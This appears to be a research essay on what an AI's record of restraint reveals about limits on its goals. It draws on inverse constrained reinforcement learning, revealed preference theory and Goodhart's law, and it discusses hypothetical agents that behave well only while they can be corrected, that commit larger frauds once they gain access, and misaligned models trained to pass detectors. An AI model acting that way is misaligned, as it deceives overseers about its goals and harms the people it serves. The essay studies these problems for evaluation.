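Observers can learn at most the shell, and they often learn less. If the expert is minimising distance, no shorter path passes through just one point on a long straight edge, so observers remain uncertain about such edges even where the expert walks beside them.

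For many purposes a robot needs only the shell, because a robot that moves in small steps cannot reach the interior without crossing it. The comparison with an AI's goals is loose, but it suggests a problem when an AI can take larger steps. If an agent has always refused to pad an invoice by a few units, its refusals are some evidence about the edge of what it will do, but they are weak evidence about the far larger step it could take if somebody gave it direct control of the donors' accounts.

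Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, show how much contact with a limit is enough to identify the simplest kind, a straight boundary. In a space with *n* dimensions, an observer can recover the boundary exactly from *n* independent points where it binds, if the observer knows which points those are and how many boundaries exist. On a flat floor, for example, two such points fix a line. Points where the boundary does not bind help only to determine which side of it is allowed. Papadimitriou and Li describe these assumptions about what the observer knows as strong, and most of their paper is about finding approximate answers without them.

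### Choosing the smallest set of limits

Researchers in machine learning call a similar problem inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and the inverse problem starts from the finished behaviour. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the observer an expert's behaviour, a model of the environment, the reward the expert was pursuing and a budget for costs. The task is to find a cost function under which that behaviour would be the best available within the budget. A budget of zero gives a hard constraint, which rules out every costly action, while a larger one gives a soft constraint, which permits costly actions as long as the expected total cost stays within the budget.

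Many sets of limits usually fit the expert's behavior. At one extreme, an observer could assume that everything the expert never did is forbidden. For the fundraising agent, this would put a bound at 60, where the ceiling happened to be. At the other extreme, the observer could assume only the limits needed to explain why the expert passed up a better option.

Researchers conventionally choose the second extreme. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2022) describes the usual goal as recovering the minimum set of constraints that best explains the expert's data. It also assumes that the observer can see the rewards, because otherwise many combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same behaviour. The convention goes back to Scobee and Sastry (2020). According to Liu et al., Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one forbidden state at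 a time, looking for options that the expert avoided despite high rewards.

The survey illustrates the convention with a traveller who takes a long detour. A barrier across the middle of the map explains the detour. Barriers along the top and bottom would have made little difference to the traveller, so the convention leaves them off the map, whether or not they exist.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the whole set of cost functions consistent with the expert's behavior instead of selecting one, which makes the remaining uncertainty explicit. But it still uses the minimal convention to decide which functions belong in the set.

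If we apply the convention to a fundraising agent that has only ever faced a ceiling of 60, we conclude that it has no bound at 100, because the ceiling already explains all of its behavior. We reach this conclusion by choosing how to treat missing evidence, without learning anything new about the agent. Whether that choice is a good one depends on how the conclusion will be used. A robot that infers too few forbidden areas may drive into one, whereas a developer who infers too few goal bounds will trust an AI less than it deserves, which is usually the safer mistake.

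### When the goal is uncertain too

The methods above mostly assume that the observer knows what the expert wants, but developers do not know this about a trained AI. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study the case in which the limits are known and the reward is not. They find that a limit in force makes the reward harder to identify.

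In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. The agent also gets some benefit from varying its choices, so it doesn't always pick the better action. With no limit, it picks the better one 88% of the time. An observer who knows how the agent weighs reward against variety can use this figure to recover the difference between the rewards, since the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2.

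Now suppose a rule caps how often the agent can pick the better action at 75%. The agent picks it exactly 75% of the time, and would do the same for any difference in reward above about 1.1, so differences of 2 and 2,000 produce identical behaviour. The observer again has a censored measurement, this time of how strongly the agent prefers the action.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, under certain technical conditions, an agent held back by an outside limit behaves exactly like an unrestricted agent whose reward includes a suitable penalty. In the example, an unrestricted agent with a reward difference of 1.1 would also choose the better action 75% of the time. No number of observations could tell the two agents apart while the cap is in place. If someone removes it, the agent it held back moves to 88%, while the agent with the milder preference stays at 75%.

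In the general version of the result, each constraint that the agent is pressing against adds a direction in which its reward could increase without changing its behaviour. A further theorem shows that an observer who wants to use the inferred reward to predict behaviour under any other limits, and after small changes in how the environment works, must know the reward exactly, apart from a constant added to every outcome. Behaviour in a single environment never determines the reward that closely when there is more than one state and the reward could be anything.

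A fundraising agent at its ceiling of 60 presents both problems. The ceiling prevents it from raising more, so the developer cannot tell how strongly it is motivated to do so. The developer also cannot tell where it would stop, because its bound at 100, if it has one, is never reached.

Chou and colleagues (2020) show that when an observer is unsure about both the goal and the limits, uncertainty about the goal can only reduce what the observer learns, because each additional possible goal may bring more explanations of the behaviour. The kind of uncertainty matters more than the amount. In one example, a robot's path goes around a box. When the cost function had 20 unknown parameters but always penalised longer paths, their method recovered the box completely. When it had only two unknown parameters but might have rewarded longer paths, the method could not establish that any point was safe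 or unsafe, because a reward for longer paths could explain the detour without an obstacle.

For a developer, the equivalent uncertainty is whether the agent had any use for what it turned down.

### What fills the gap

When several goals fit the data equally well, choosing between them requires something beyond the data. Roboticists often add an explicit assumption. In their 2018 paper, Chou and colleagues let the user specify in advance that some forbidden regions are more plausible than others, for example those that form one connected piece. With a preference for smooth regions, one version of their method reconstructed a U-shaped region without error. However, adding such a preference means the method no longer guarantees that the points it marks as forbidden really are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise show that an observer can identify a reward exactly by considering only a suitably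 restricted class of rewards, but only if the true reward belongs to that class.

Training a neural network also selects one solution from the many that fit, although nobody has to state the assumption behind the choice. The finished agent has a definite set of weights, so it will do something when its ceiling rises to 500, even if it never raised more than 60 in training. If several goals earned the same score, which one the agent ends up with depends on the training process's *inductive bias*, its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The network's design, its initial weights and the text it learned from first can all affect this bias. We cannot tell from the tied scores whether it favours bounded goals.

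The developer's own assumptions matter in a similar way. Suppose an agent has refused to forge invoices for a gain of 20 units, and two developers want to know whether it would also refuse for 400. A sceptical developer thinks the strength of its reluctance, *w*, is finite and at least 10. She puts the chance that *w* exceeds *g* at 10/*g* for any *g* of at least 10, so doubling *g* halves the chance. A more hopeful developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a strict rule, and agrees with the sceptic about *w* if it doesn't.

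After seeing the refusal, the sceptic puts the chance that the agent would refuse 400 at 5%, while the hopeful developer puts it at 68%. Further refusals at 20 change neither figure. If they saw the agent refuse 200, the sceptic's figure would rise to 50% and the hopeful developer's to 98%. Offering 400 would show whether the agent refuses it, but the offer would itself give the agent the opportunity they were worried about.

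## How do economists tell what people want from what they can afford?

Economists who study shoppers face a version of the developer's problem. A purchase depends on what the shopper wants and what she can afford, but an observer sees only the purchase. Economists use revealed preference theory to try to separate the two by comparing choices made at different prices and incomes.

Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. It starts from the idea that someone who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Samuelson's weak axiom requires that she never reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. In 1950 Houthakker extended the rule to exclude longer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Both assumed that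 the observer knew what the shopper would buy at every possible price. Afriat worked out in 1967 what can be learned from a finite list of purchases.

### Two goods and two budgets

Suppose a shopper spends 12 a week on bread and cheese. In week 1 a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and she buys 8 loaves and 2 cheeses. She reveals that she likes this bundle at least as much as anything else she could have bought for 12.

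Many different preferences would lead to the same purchase. The shopper might always spend two-thirds of her money on bread, or she might always want four loaves with each cheese. If the prices swap in week 2, she will buy 4 loaves and 4 cheeses under the first rule, but about 5.3 loaves and 1.3 cheeses under the second. Her week 2 purchase can therefore distinguish between two explanations that fit week 1 equally well.

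Some pairs of purchases rule out every preference in which more is better.

| Week 1 purchase | Week 2 purchase | What the pair reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 8 loaves, 2 cheeses | 4 loaves, 4 cheeses | She likes the first at least as much, since she could have afforded the second in week 1 |
| 8 loaves, 2 cheeses | 2 loaves, 8 cheeses | Nothing about which she prefers, since each was too expensive in the other week |
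| 2 loaves, 5 cheeses | 5 loaves, 2 cheeses | A contradiction |

In the last row, each bundle would have cost only 9 in the week when she bought the other. She could have bought it and spent the remaining 3 on more food, so each purchase implies that she strictly prefers the bundle she chose. These two preferences contradict each other, which is possible only because the budgets cross, with each allowing some bundles that the other does not.

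The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* forbids such contradictions in chains of any length. If each purchase in a chain is revealed to be at least as good as the next, the last cannot be revealed to be strictly better than the first. By Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some utility function in which more is always better explains every purchase (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

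### The missing yacht

The test depends on the assumption that more is better. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, no purchases could ever fail the test, because a shopper who was indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. Economists therefore assume at least that the shopper is never fully satisfied, meaning there is always a bundle close to her current one that she would prefer. This assumption rules out a goal bound of the "enough" kind before anyone looks at the data.

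Afriat's theorem also shows that purchases alone cannot put such a bound back. The first row of the table fits the utility function

*U* = min(*b* + 2*c*, 2*b* + *c*),

where *b* is the number of loaves and *c* the number of cheeses. The highest value she can reach on either budget is 12, and both purchases reach it. A shopper with this function always wants more food. But we could cap the function at 15, so that she wanted nothing beyond that point, and it would explain both purchases equally well. The theorem guarantees that whenever purchases pass the test, at least one explanation has no cap.

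A person's purchases also don't show whether she wants things she could never afford. Revealed preference compares a purchase only with things that cost no more, so if she has 12 a week to spend, her shopping is consistent with both a longing for yachts and complete indifference to them. She may still have a definite preference. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) notes that people can have preferences about purely hypothetical situations, such as what they would do if they became emperor of Rome.

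### When nobody records the budget

So far the observer has known what the shopper could afford. *Revealed cardinal preference* (Sákovics, 2013) gives an example in which the observer doesn't. A shopper chooses between goods A and B. When A costs 1 and B costs 3, she buys B. When the price of B falls to 2, she switches to A. The standard theory can explain this seemingly odd switch, because she may always prefer B but have had less than 2 to spend the second time.

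To fix this, Sákovics assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to the shopper on both occasions. Her first choice then implies that B is worth at least 2 more to her than A, and her second that it is worth at most 1 more. No preference fits both, so the test now rejects her choices, but only because an assumption about her has replaced a missing observation.

Economists often assume that a shopper's budget is the amount she spent. If she spends 12 because she has had enough, and goes home with 50 in her purse, this method treats her as if she had only 12 and stopped because she could afford no more.

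*Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices* (Crawford and Polisson, 2016) shows that economists can test a shopper's choices against the theory even when they know only some of the prices the shopper faced. But if they know nothing about the budget, they can explain any purchase by supposing that the shopper could afford nothing better.

A log of an agent's behaviour can have the same defect. Suppose it shows that the fundraising agent raised exactly 100 on three occasions. This is some evidence of a bound on its goal if the ceilings were 100, 300 and 500, but not if the ceiling was 100 each time. Readers of the log can't tell which was the case unless somebody also recorded the ceilings.

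### What a pass is worth

*How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) describes a well-known difficulty in interpreting a pass on a revealed preference test. The result might be a triumph for economic theory, or the test might be so lenient that "almost anything goes".

A test's *power* is the chance that it will catch a departure from the theory when there is one. To calculate it, economists have to say what the departure looks like. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand, the most common choice is a shopper who spends the whole budget at random, which goes back to Bronars (1987). In the bread and cheese example, this shopper contradicts herself only if she buys fewer than 4 loaves in week 1 and fewer than 4 cheeses in week 2. Each has a one in three chance, so the power is 1/9 and a random shopper passes 89% of the time.

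If she instead faced the same prices in both weeks but had twice as much money in the second, she could never fail the test, because she could not have afforded her week 2 bundle in week 1. The test would have zero power, even though her budget changed.

Beatty and Crawford use a measure of *predictive success*, based on an idea of Reinhard Selten's, that accounts for how easy a test is to pass. It is the proportion of real shoppers who pass minus the proportion of all possible choices that would pass. Even if 85% of shoppers passed the bread and cheese test, the measure would be about −0.04, slightly worse than for people choosing at random.

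Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that, for a fixed number of observations, the test loses its power as the number of goods grows. In their illustration with two budgets, about 82% of possible choices pass with two goods and about 95% with three. To contradict herself, the shopper must put much of her money into goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion, and when there are many goods, most ways of dividing the money spread it too evenly for that.

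They also ran simulations with price variation like that in grocery data from 2,100 Denver-area households. With ten observations, more than 90% of random choices passed the test once there were nine goods. Even with 50 observations, 95% passed when there were 20 goods.

Extra assumptions can restore some of the test's power. With 24 goods and ten observations, 99.96% of random choices passed. Crawford and Tian then divided the goods into six groups of four and required choices to be consistent within each group as well as overall. At most about 7% of random choices passed this stricter test, which is appropriate only if the shopper's preferences within a group do not depend on what she buys outside it.

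Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many observations are needed to detect a departure of a given size. They compare someone who makes ten consistent shopping trips to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice test by guessing. Their method gives a sufficient number if purchases change smoothly with prices and income and the analyst knows how abruptly they can change. The accuracy it guarantees is an average over budgets drawn from the same distribution as those observed, so a budget far outside the observed range may have no weight in that average.

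A test's power also depends on which alternative it is meant to detect. A shopper who always wants more will pass every one of these tests, since the theory describes just such a shopper. A developer who wants to know whether an agent has a bound needs a test that can detect an agent without one. If the supposed bound is 100 and the agent can get at most 60, the test has no power to do this.

### Norms, sour grapes and unnoticed options

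Even an observer who knows someone's budget can misread their choices. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. In one of his examples, a guest declines the last apple in a bowl but takes that same apple when there is a second one beside it. The guest seems to prefer nothing to the apple in the first case and the apple to nothing in the second, but the choices are consistent once we know that the guest thinks it rude to take the last one.

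A fundraising agent could produce a similar puzzle. Suppose it stops at 100 when the donors have 120 between them, but raises 300 when they have 1,000. The agent may have a finite reluctance to exceed 100, which the larger prize overcame. Or it may have followed a rule both times about leaving donors enough to live on. If the donors had 1,000 but needed 900 of it, the first explanation predicts that the agent would still raise more than 100, and the second predicts that it wouldn't.

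Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, concludes that modern revealed preference theory partly escapes Sen's objections, which still apply outside consumer choice and markets. Separately, Rubinstein and Salant worry that someone could consistently choose whatever made him least happy. His choices would still fit a preference ordering, but it would be the reverse of his real one. This is a serious problem for an economist who wants to make people better off, but it matters less to a developer who only wants to predict what an agent will do.

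The philosopher Jon Elster describes a different problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A person with an *adaptive preference* has unconsciously adjusted what they want to fit what is available. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately learning to be content with less, and from discovering by experience that one dislikes something. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it may reverse when the option becomes available.

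This complicates the distinction between a goal bound and an outside constraint. The fox really doesn't want the grapes, so its restraint comes from its preferences, but it has those preferences only because the branch is too high. An agent trained under a ceiling of 60 might likewise come to treat 60 as enough. It would then have a real bound, but that bound might disappear if the ceiling were raised.

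People also overlook options. Rubinstein and Salant imagine an employer who receives the files of candidates A and B in alphabetical order and picks A. An observer might infer that the employer thinks A is better, but the employer took the top file without reading either.

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) proposes a way to infer what someone noticed. Suppose she chooses one hotel from a list, then chooses a different one after somebody deletes a third. The method assumes that deleting an option she hadn't noticed wouldn't change which others she notices. Under that assumption, she must have noticed the deleted hotel, so she preferred her original choice to it. If her choice stays the same, the observer can't tell whether she rejected the deleted hotel or never saw it.

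A developer could run the same test by removing an agent's access to an account it has never touched. If the agent's behaviour then changes, and nothing else has changed, the agent had probably taken the account into consideration. This helps to rule out the possibility that the agent was unaware of the account, and the developer doesn't have to offer the agent a larger prize.

### When the money arrives

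Comparing rich and poor people is a weak way to learn what the poor would do with more money, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Lotteries come closer to an experiment because they pick winners at random from among the players.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) used official records to track the earnings of a large sample of Swedish lottery players, comparing those who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, so a prize of a million kronor reduced earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was similar across sex, age and education.

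Before the win, someone who went to work every day might have done so only for the wage, or might have kept working even if they needed the money less. The small fall in earnings is evidence that most winners were not waiting for the first chance to stop. But most people could not live on a million kronor for the rest of their lives, so the study does not show what the winners would do if they never needed to earn again.

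In *Windfall Gains and Stock Market Participation* (2021), Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues used Swedish lottery data to study share ownership. Many households own no shares, and one explanation is that they have too little money to make starting worth the cost and trouble. Among players who owned no shares before the lottery, a $150,000 windfall raised the probability of owning some by 12 percentage points. It had no discernible effect on players who already owned shares.

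Lack of money was therefore keeping some people out of the stock market, but most of those who had owned no shares still bought none after a large windfall. The researchers' economic model predicted far more new shareholders than there were, even when they assumed that starting to invest cost as much as 31,000 dollars. Further analysis suggested that procrastination and pessimism about returns were major reasons for the difference. The windfalls showed that lack of money could not explain most of the abstention, but the researchers needed other evidence to find out what did. Some of these people may still buy shares without becoming any richer, if they grow more optimistic or stop putting it off.

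### Changing an AI's options

AI developers should likewise vary the feasible set, and on each run they should record what the agent could have done as well as what it did. They should choose ceilings at which agents with and without the bound would behave differently.

*Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022) gives a sense of how much variation is enough. Any fixed number of purchases leaves some preferences undetermined. But suppose prices and incomes keep varying until the purchases come arbitrarily close to every bundle in some region. If the shopper strictly prefers one bundle in that region to another, a finite number of purchases will eventually reveal it. The result assumes that her preferences are smooth and stable, and that she always prefers more to less. It does not cover bundles outside the region, so her grocery choices could reveal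 all her preferences about food without making it any clearer whether she wants the yacht. As with the expert's routes, the observer learns from options the chooser had but did not take.

The comparison with lottery winners has a serious weakness. A winner has largely the same memories, habits and tastes after the draw. An AI system usually becomes more capable because developers have trained it further or replaced it with a new model, and either may also change its goals. If an agent stopped at 100 under a ceiling of 120, and its successor raises 500 under a ceiling of 500, the developer cannot tell whether the old agent's reluctance was finite or the new agent never had any. The economists' methods depend on stable preferences, so they do not separate these explanations.

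Some gains in power do resemble a windfall. When an agent receives a password and nothing else about it changes, a developer can run exact copies of it with and without the new access, which no lottery allows with people. If an AI's training were finished in confinement, as Carlsmith prefers, more of its later gain in power would come from new access rather than from changes to the AI itself. Any further training would weaken the comparison, because it would change the AI too.

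## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

A developer who treats a clean record as a sign of restraint is using something easy to observe in place of something hard to observe. Economists know the risk of such substitutes as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For instance, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which, according to Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, made the number of lines an even worse guide to productivity than before.

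Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the substitute measure a proxy. A Goodhart effect, in their definition, occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. They describe four variants:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so anyone who picks high scorers also picks lucky ones. If merit and luck follow equally wide bell curves, a candidate who scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better.
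- *Extremal*: the search for a high score leads into conditions so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds.
- *Causal*: somebody changes the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with other aims exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

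An AI that behaves well only while someone can correct it fits the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The extremal variant doesn't require the AI to scheme, so it is the closest match for a limit that a system has never been able to reach.

### Outside the range where a measure works

Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways an extremal failure can happen. In the first, the same relationship holds everywhere, but people have learned too simple a version of it. Suppose the value to people of raising *x* units is *x* − *x*²/400. A developer who has only seen sums of up to 20 units could take the value to be *x*, since the true value in that range is at most 5% below *x*. At 400 units, the developer would estimate a value of 400, but the true value is 0.

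In the second, the relationship itself changes at some point. Wind speed varies with height in one way within the layer of air that the surface affects and in another way above it, so a rule that is exactly right lower down fails higher up. The change can also be in the instrument, as with wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their makers designed them for.

Here the proxy is observed restraint, meaning that a system has stayed within a limit, and the target is real restraint, meaning that it would stay within the limit if it could gain by exceeding it. In ordinary conditions observed restraint is a fair guide to real restraint, because future temptations resemble past ones. Both kinds of failure, too simple a model and a change of regime, can occur when the system becomes more powerful. A developer who has seen an agent refuse every small fraud and concludes that it never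 commits fraud has too simple a model if a large enough gain would overcome the agent's reluctance. The ceiling on how much money an agent can raise produces a change of regime, because agents that would stop at different points above the ceiling all raise the same sum, just as a wind gauge that cannot read above 60 gives the same reading in a gale and a hurricane.

### What a clean record is worth

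Bayes' rule shows how much an unbroken record should raise a developer's confidence. Let *q* be the developer's initial probability that a system has the bound. Let *p* be the chance that a system without the bound would reveal this in any one episode, and assume that a system with the bound never exceeds it. After *n* independent episodes with no violation, the probability that the system has the bound is

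*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

Suppose *q* is 50%. If *p* is 2%, an unbounded system has a chance of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of getting through 100 episodes without a violation. A clean record therefore raises the developer's confidence that the system is bounded to about 88%. If *p* is 0, an unbounded system always has a clean record too, so the developer's confidence stays at 50%.

| Chance of exposure per episode, *p* | After 100 clean episodes | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
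|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 52% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 52% | 73% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Running more episodes can make up for a small *p*, but not for a *p* of zero. *p* is the chance that an episode offers a usable opportunity, multiplied by the chance that an unbounded system would take it. If one episode in ten offers an opportunity and the system would take one in five of them, *p* is 2%. If the system lacks the power to exceed the limit, no episode offers a usable opportunity, so *p* is zero however likely the system would be to take one.

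Developers know how many episodes they have run, but they usually have to guess *p*. If they think it might be 0, clean episodes can raise their confidence only up to a limit, as with tests in confinement. For instance, if *p* is equally likely to be 2% or 0 for an unbounded system, no number of clean episodes can raise confidence from 50% to more than 67%. The assumption of independence also matters, because a hundred runs of one scenario may amount to little more than a single test if a system that ignores the opportunity once would ignore it every time.

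*Calibrating alignment evals* similarly argues that a 97% pass rate on any safety test means little unless people know the test's sensitivity, the share of bad systems it catches. Suppose people are 50% confident that a system is good, and good systems always pass. A pass raises their confidence to 71% if the test catches 60% of bad systems, and to 99% if it catches 99% of them.

### Whether anybody selected for restraint

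Goodhart's law fits this case imperfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant say that extremal failures require selection pressure, meaning that somebody favours options with high scores and so pushes the system into conditions it has not met before. When an administrator gives an agent a password, the agent leaves the tested range because it has new power, not because anybody selected it for its record of restraint. This is a failure of extrapolation, and whether to call it Goodhart's law depends on how broadly one uses the name. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that any natural definition broad enough to include the regressional variant is very broad.

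Calling this problem Goodhart's law suggests a remedy that would not help. If pressure on a measure makes it unreliable, developers can protect the measure by reducing the pressure. But a developer who never rewarded restraint or used it to choose between models would still learn nothing from a clean record at low capability.

Developers select for high scores on restraint when they keep the models that score well and discard or retrain the rest. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that discarding and retraining have different effects. Suppose only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, one with the goals its developers intended, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who discards every model that fails therefore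 ends up with an aligned one half the time.

If the developer instead trains each model until it passes, the chance is probably still about 10%. The example assumes that a small change to the weights can turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes, so training may remove the evidence of misalignment but leave the misalignment. The post compares this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks passers-by to translate a sentence, while the other advertises the sentence and the prize in advance, so anyone can look up the answer.

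The 50% figure follows from arithmetic, but the 10% figure is a judgement about how training would go. The post also concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned, and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others, discarding the failures raises the chance of getting an aligned model to only about 2%. One commenter adds that training methods may tend to work or fail together, in which case trying another method helps less. The line between the two approaches is also not always clear. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, notes that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment. Developers also look at which models failed before deciding what to try next, so information from the test leaks into training.

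All of this assumes that misaligned models sometimes fail the test because they are misaligned. If the test concerns a limit that no model can reach, all 1,000 models pass, so the developer has no failures to discard and is left with the original 10%.

Ordinary training also selects among agents, even if nobody measures restraint. It rewards each extra unit of money, so it favours agents whose stopping points are too high to reach, and therefore to observe, during training.

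### Goodhart's curse

An agent also selects among possible plans, picking the one that scores highest by its goal. This can lead to what Yudkowsky named *Goodhart's curse*, which combines Goodhart's law with the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency for the option that looks best to be one that has been overestimated.

In Arbital's example, five actions are each worth 10 dollars, and estimates of their value are typically off by about 2 dollars. Five others are each worth −20 dollars, and their estimates are typically off by about 100 dollars. The estimates are unbiased, but someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will pick a bad one about nine times in ten. Considering more options makes the problem worse because it creates more chances for large errors.

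Suppose people have values *V* and an AI has a goal *U* that approximates them. When the AI searches for the outcome with the highest *U*, it will tend to find outcomes where *U* is higher than *V*. A more capable AI searches more widely and finds smaller flaws in the approximation. Greater ability means stronger selection here, so Goodhart's law fits the relationship between an AI's goal and people's values better than it fits the relationship between an AI's record and its goal.

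Arbital describes a form of restraint that would disappear as an AI learned more. Programmers define the AI's goal in terms of facts about human brains that it does not yet know. While it is uncertain about those facts, it avoids drastic acts and treats a shout of "stop" as useful evidence. This caution is not a pretense, but it depends on the uncertainty. Once the AI scans a brain and settles the question, it no longer needs the shout as evidence. If the programmers' definition was slightly wrong, people lose the protection that the AI's uncertainty had given them from the error.

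According to Arbital, nobody has convincingly set out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution and tend to rise together, choosing the highest value of one is still the best way to get a high value of the other. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far does not help achieve the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

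*When is Goodhart catastrophic* reaches a similar result for a proxy that equals true value plus independent random error. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge true values, the search mostly finds errors. A reviewer objects that error and value are unlikely to be independent, and that the usual worry is a proxy that behaves differently in different domains. Observed restraint is a proxy of that kind.

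### Does a flawed proxy always lead to harm?

Many discussions of misaligned AI rely on a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the world has several features that people value, and past a certain point, getting more of one means having less of another. They proved that an AI maximising a proxy that leaves out some of these features will, in the long run, drive every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts this theorem but argues that the condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used to derive serious harm from it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

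In one of Neth's examples, the features are happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). The value of the world is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An AI that maximises only happiness ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. If the world began at (3, 3), its value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it began at (2, 2), its value rises from 4 to about 4.25.

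The original condition holds in both cases, so it cannot distinguish harm from benefit. It guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. It also excludes any scale of value that has a worst possible outcome, although a proxy could clearly do harm on such a scale. Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and that every achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. This condition holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). Where it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

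So an agent that lacks a limit its developers wanted on its goals will not necessarily do harm. But the floor under beauty is an outside constraint, and good results that depend on it may not last. If beauty could fall to −3, the same AI would lower the world's value to about 1.3, well below either starting point.

Neth also stresses that the results concern the long run and do not show how quickly harm would arrive. Events outside an AI's control might prevent the harm altogether, though he thinks it unwise to count on that. He adds that a proxy can be flawed even if it omits nothing. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this point with the example of a restaurant's AI that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but weighs them differently. The AI may give up satisfaction entirely to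 serve more meals.

### How much optimisation is too much?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, formulate an "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. Someone could accept this claim and still think that no AI anyone builds will be dangerous, because it does not specify how much optimisation is too much. To show that a particular system is dangerous, one would have to estimate how much optimisation of its goal would be dangerous and how much the system can apply.

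Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if pursuing it with ever greater power is certain to bring human value down to its minimum. In one of their examples, an AI controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which causes a crash. The AI assigns the same values to the first three but values the crash at 1. Cross and colleagues prove that in a world that varies continuously, every test of how closely an AI's values match people's can be passed by some catastrophic proxy if the test permits any error.

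They emphasise that this does not mean catastrophic proxies are likely. Their proof takes an otherwise accurate proxy and adds a thin spike at the worst possible point, which they describe as not particularly natural. Estimating the danger would require knowing how often training produces each kind of proxy.

The railway example also shows how much the outcome depends on the amount of optimisation. One of their models of an optimiser multiplies the initial probability of each setting by e^(*kg*), where *k* is the AI's optimising power and *g* is the value it assigns to the setting, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the crash setting starts with a probability of 0.1% and the others are equally likely. The table gives the average value to people, with and without a mechanical lock that makes the crash setting impossible.

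| Optimising power, *k* | Crash setting locked | Crash setting available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

With the lock, more power only helps, and the AI's record doesn't show how it regards crashes. Without the lock, a moderate amount of power still does better than chance, but a large amount is disastrous. If the crash setting were a thousand times rarer at the start, the same decline would occur about 69 units of *k* later.

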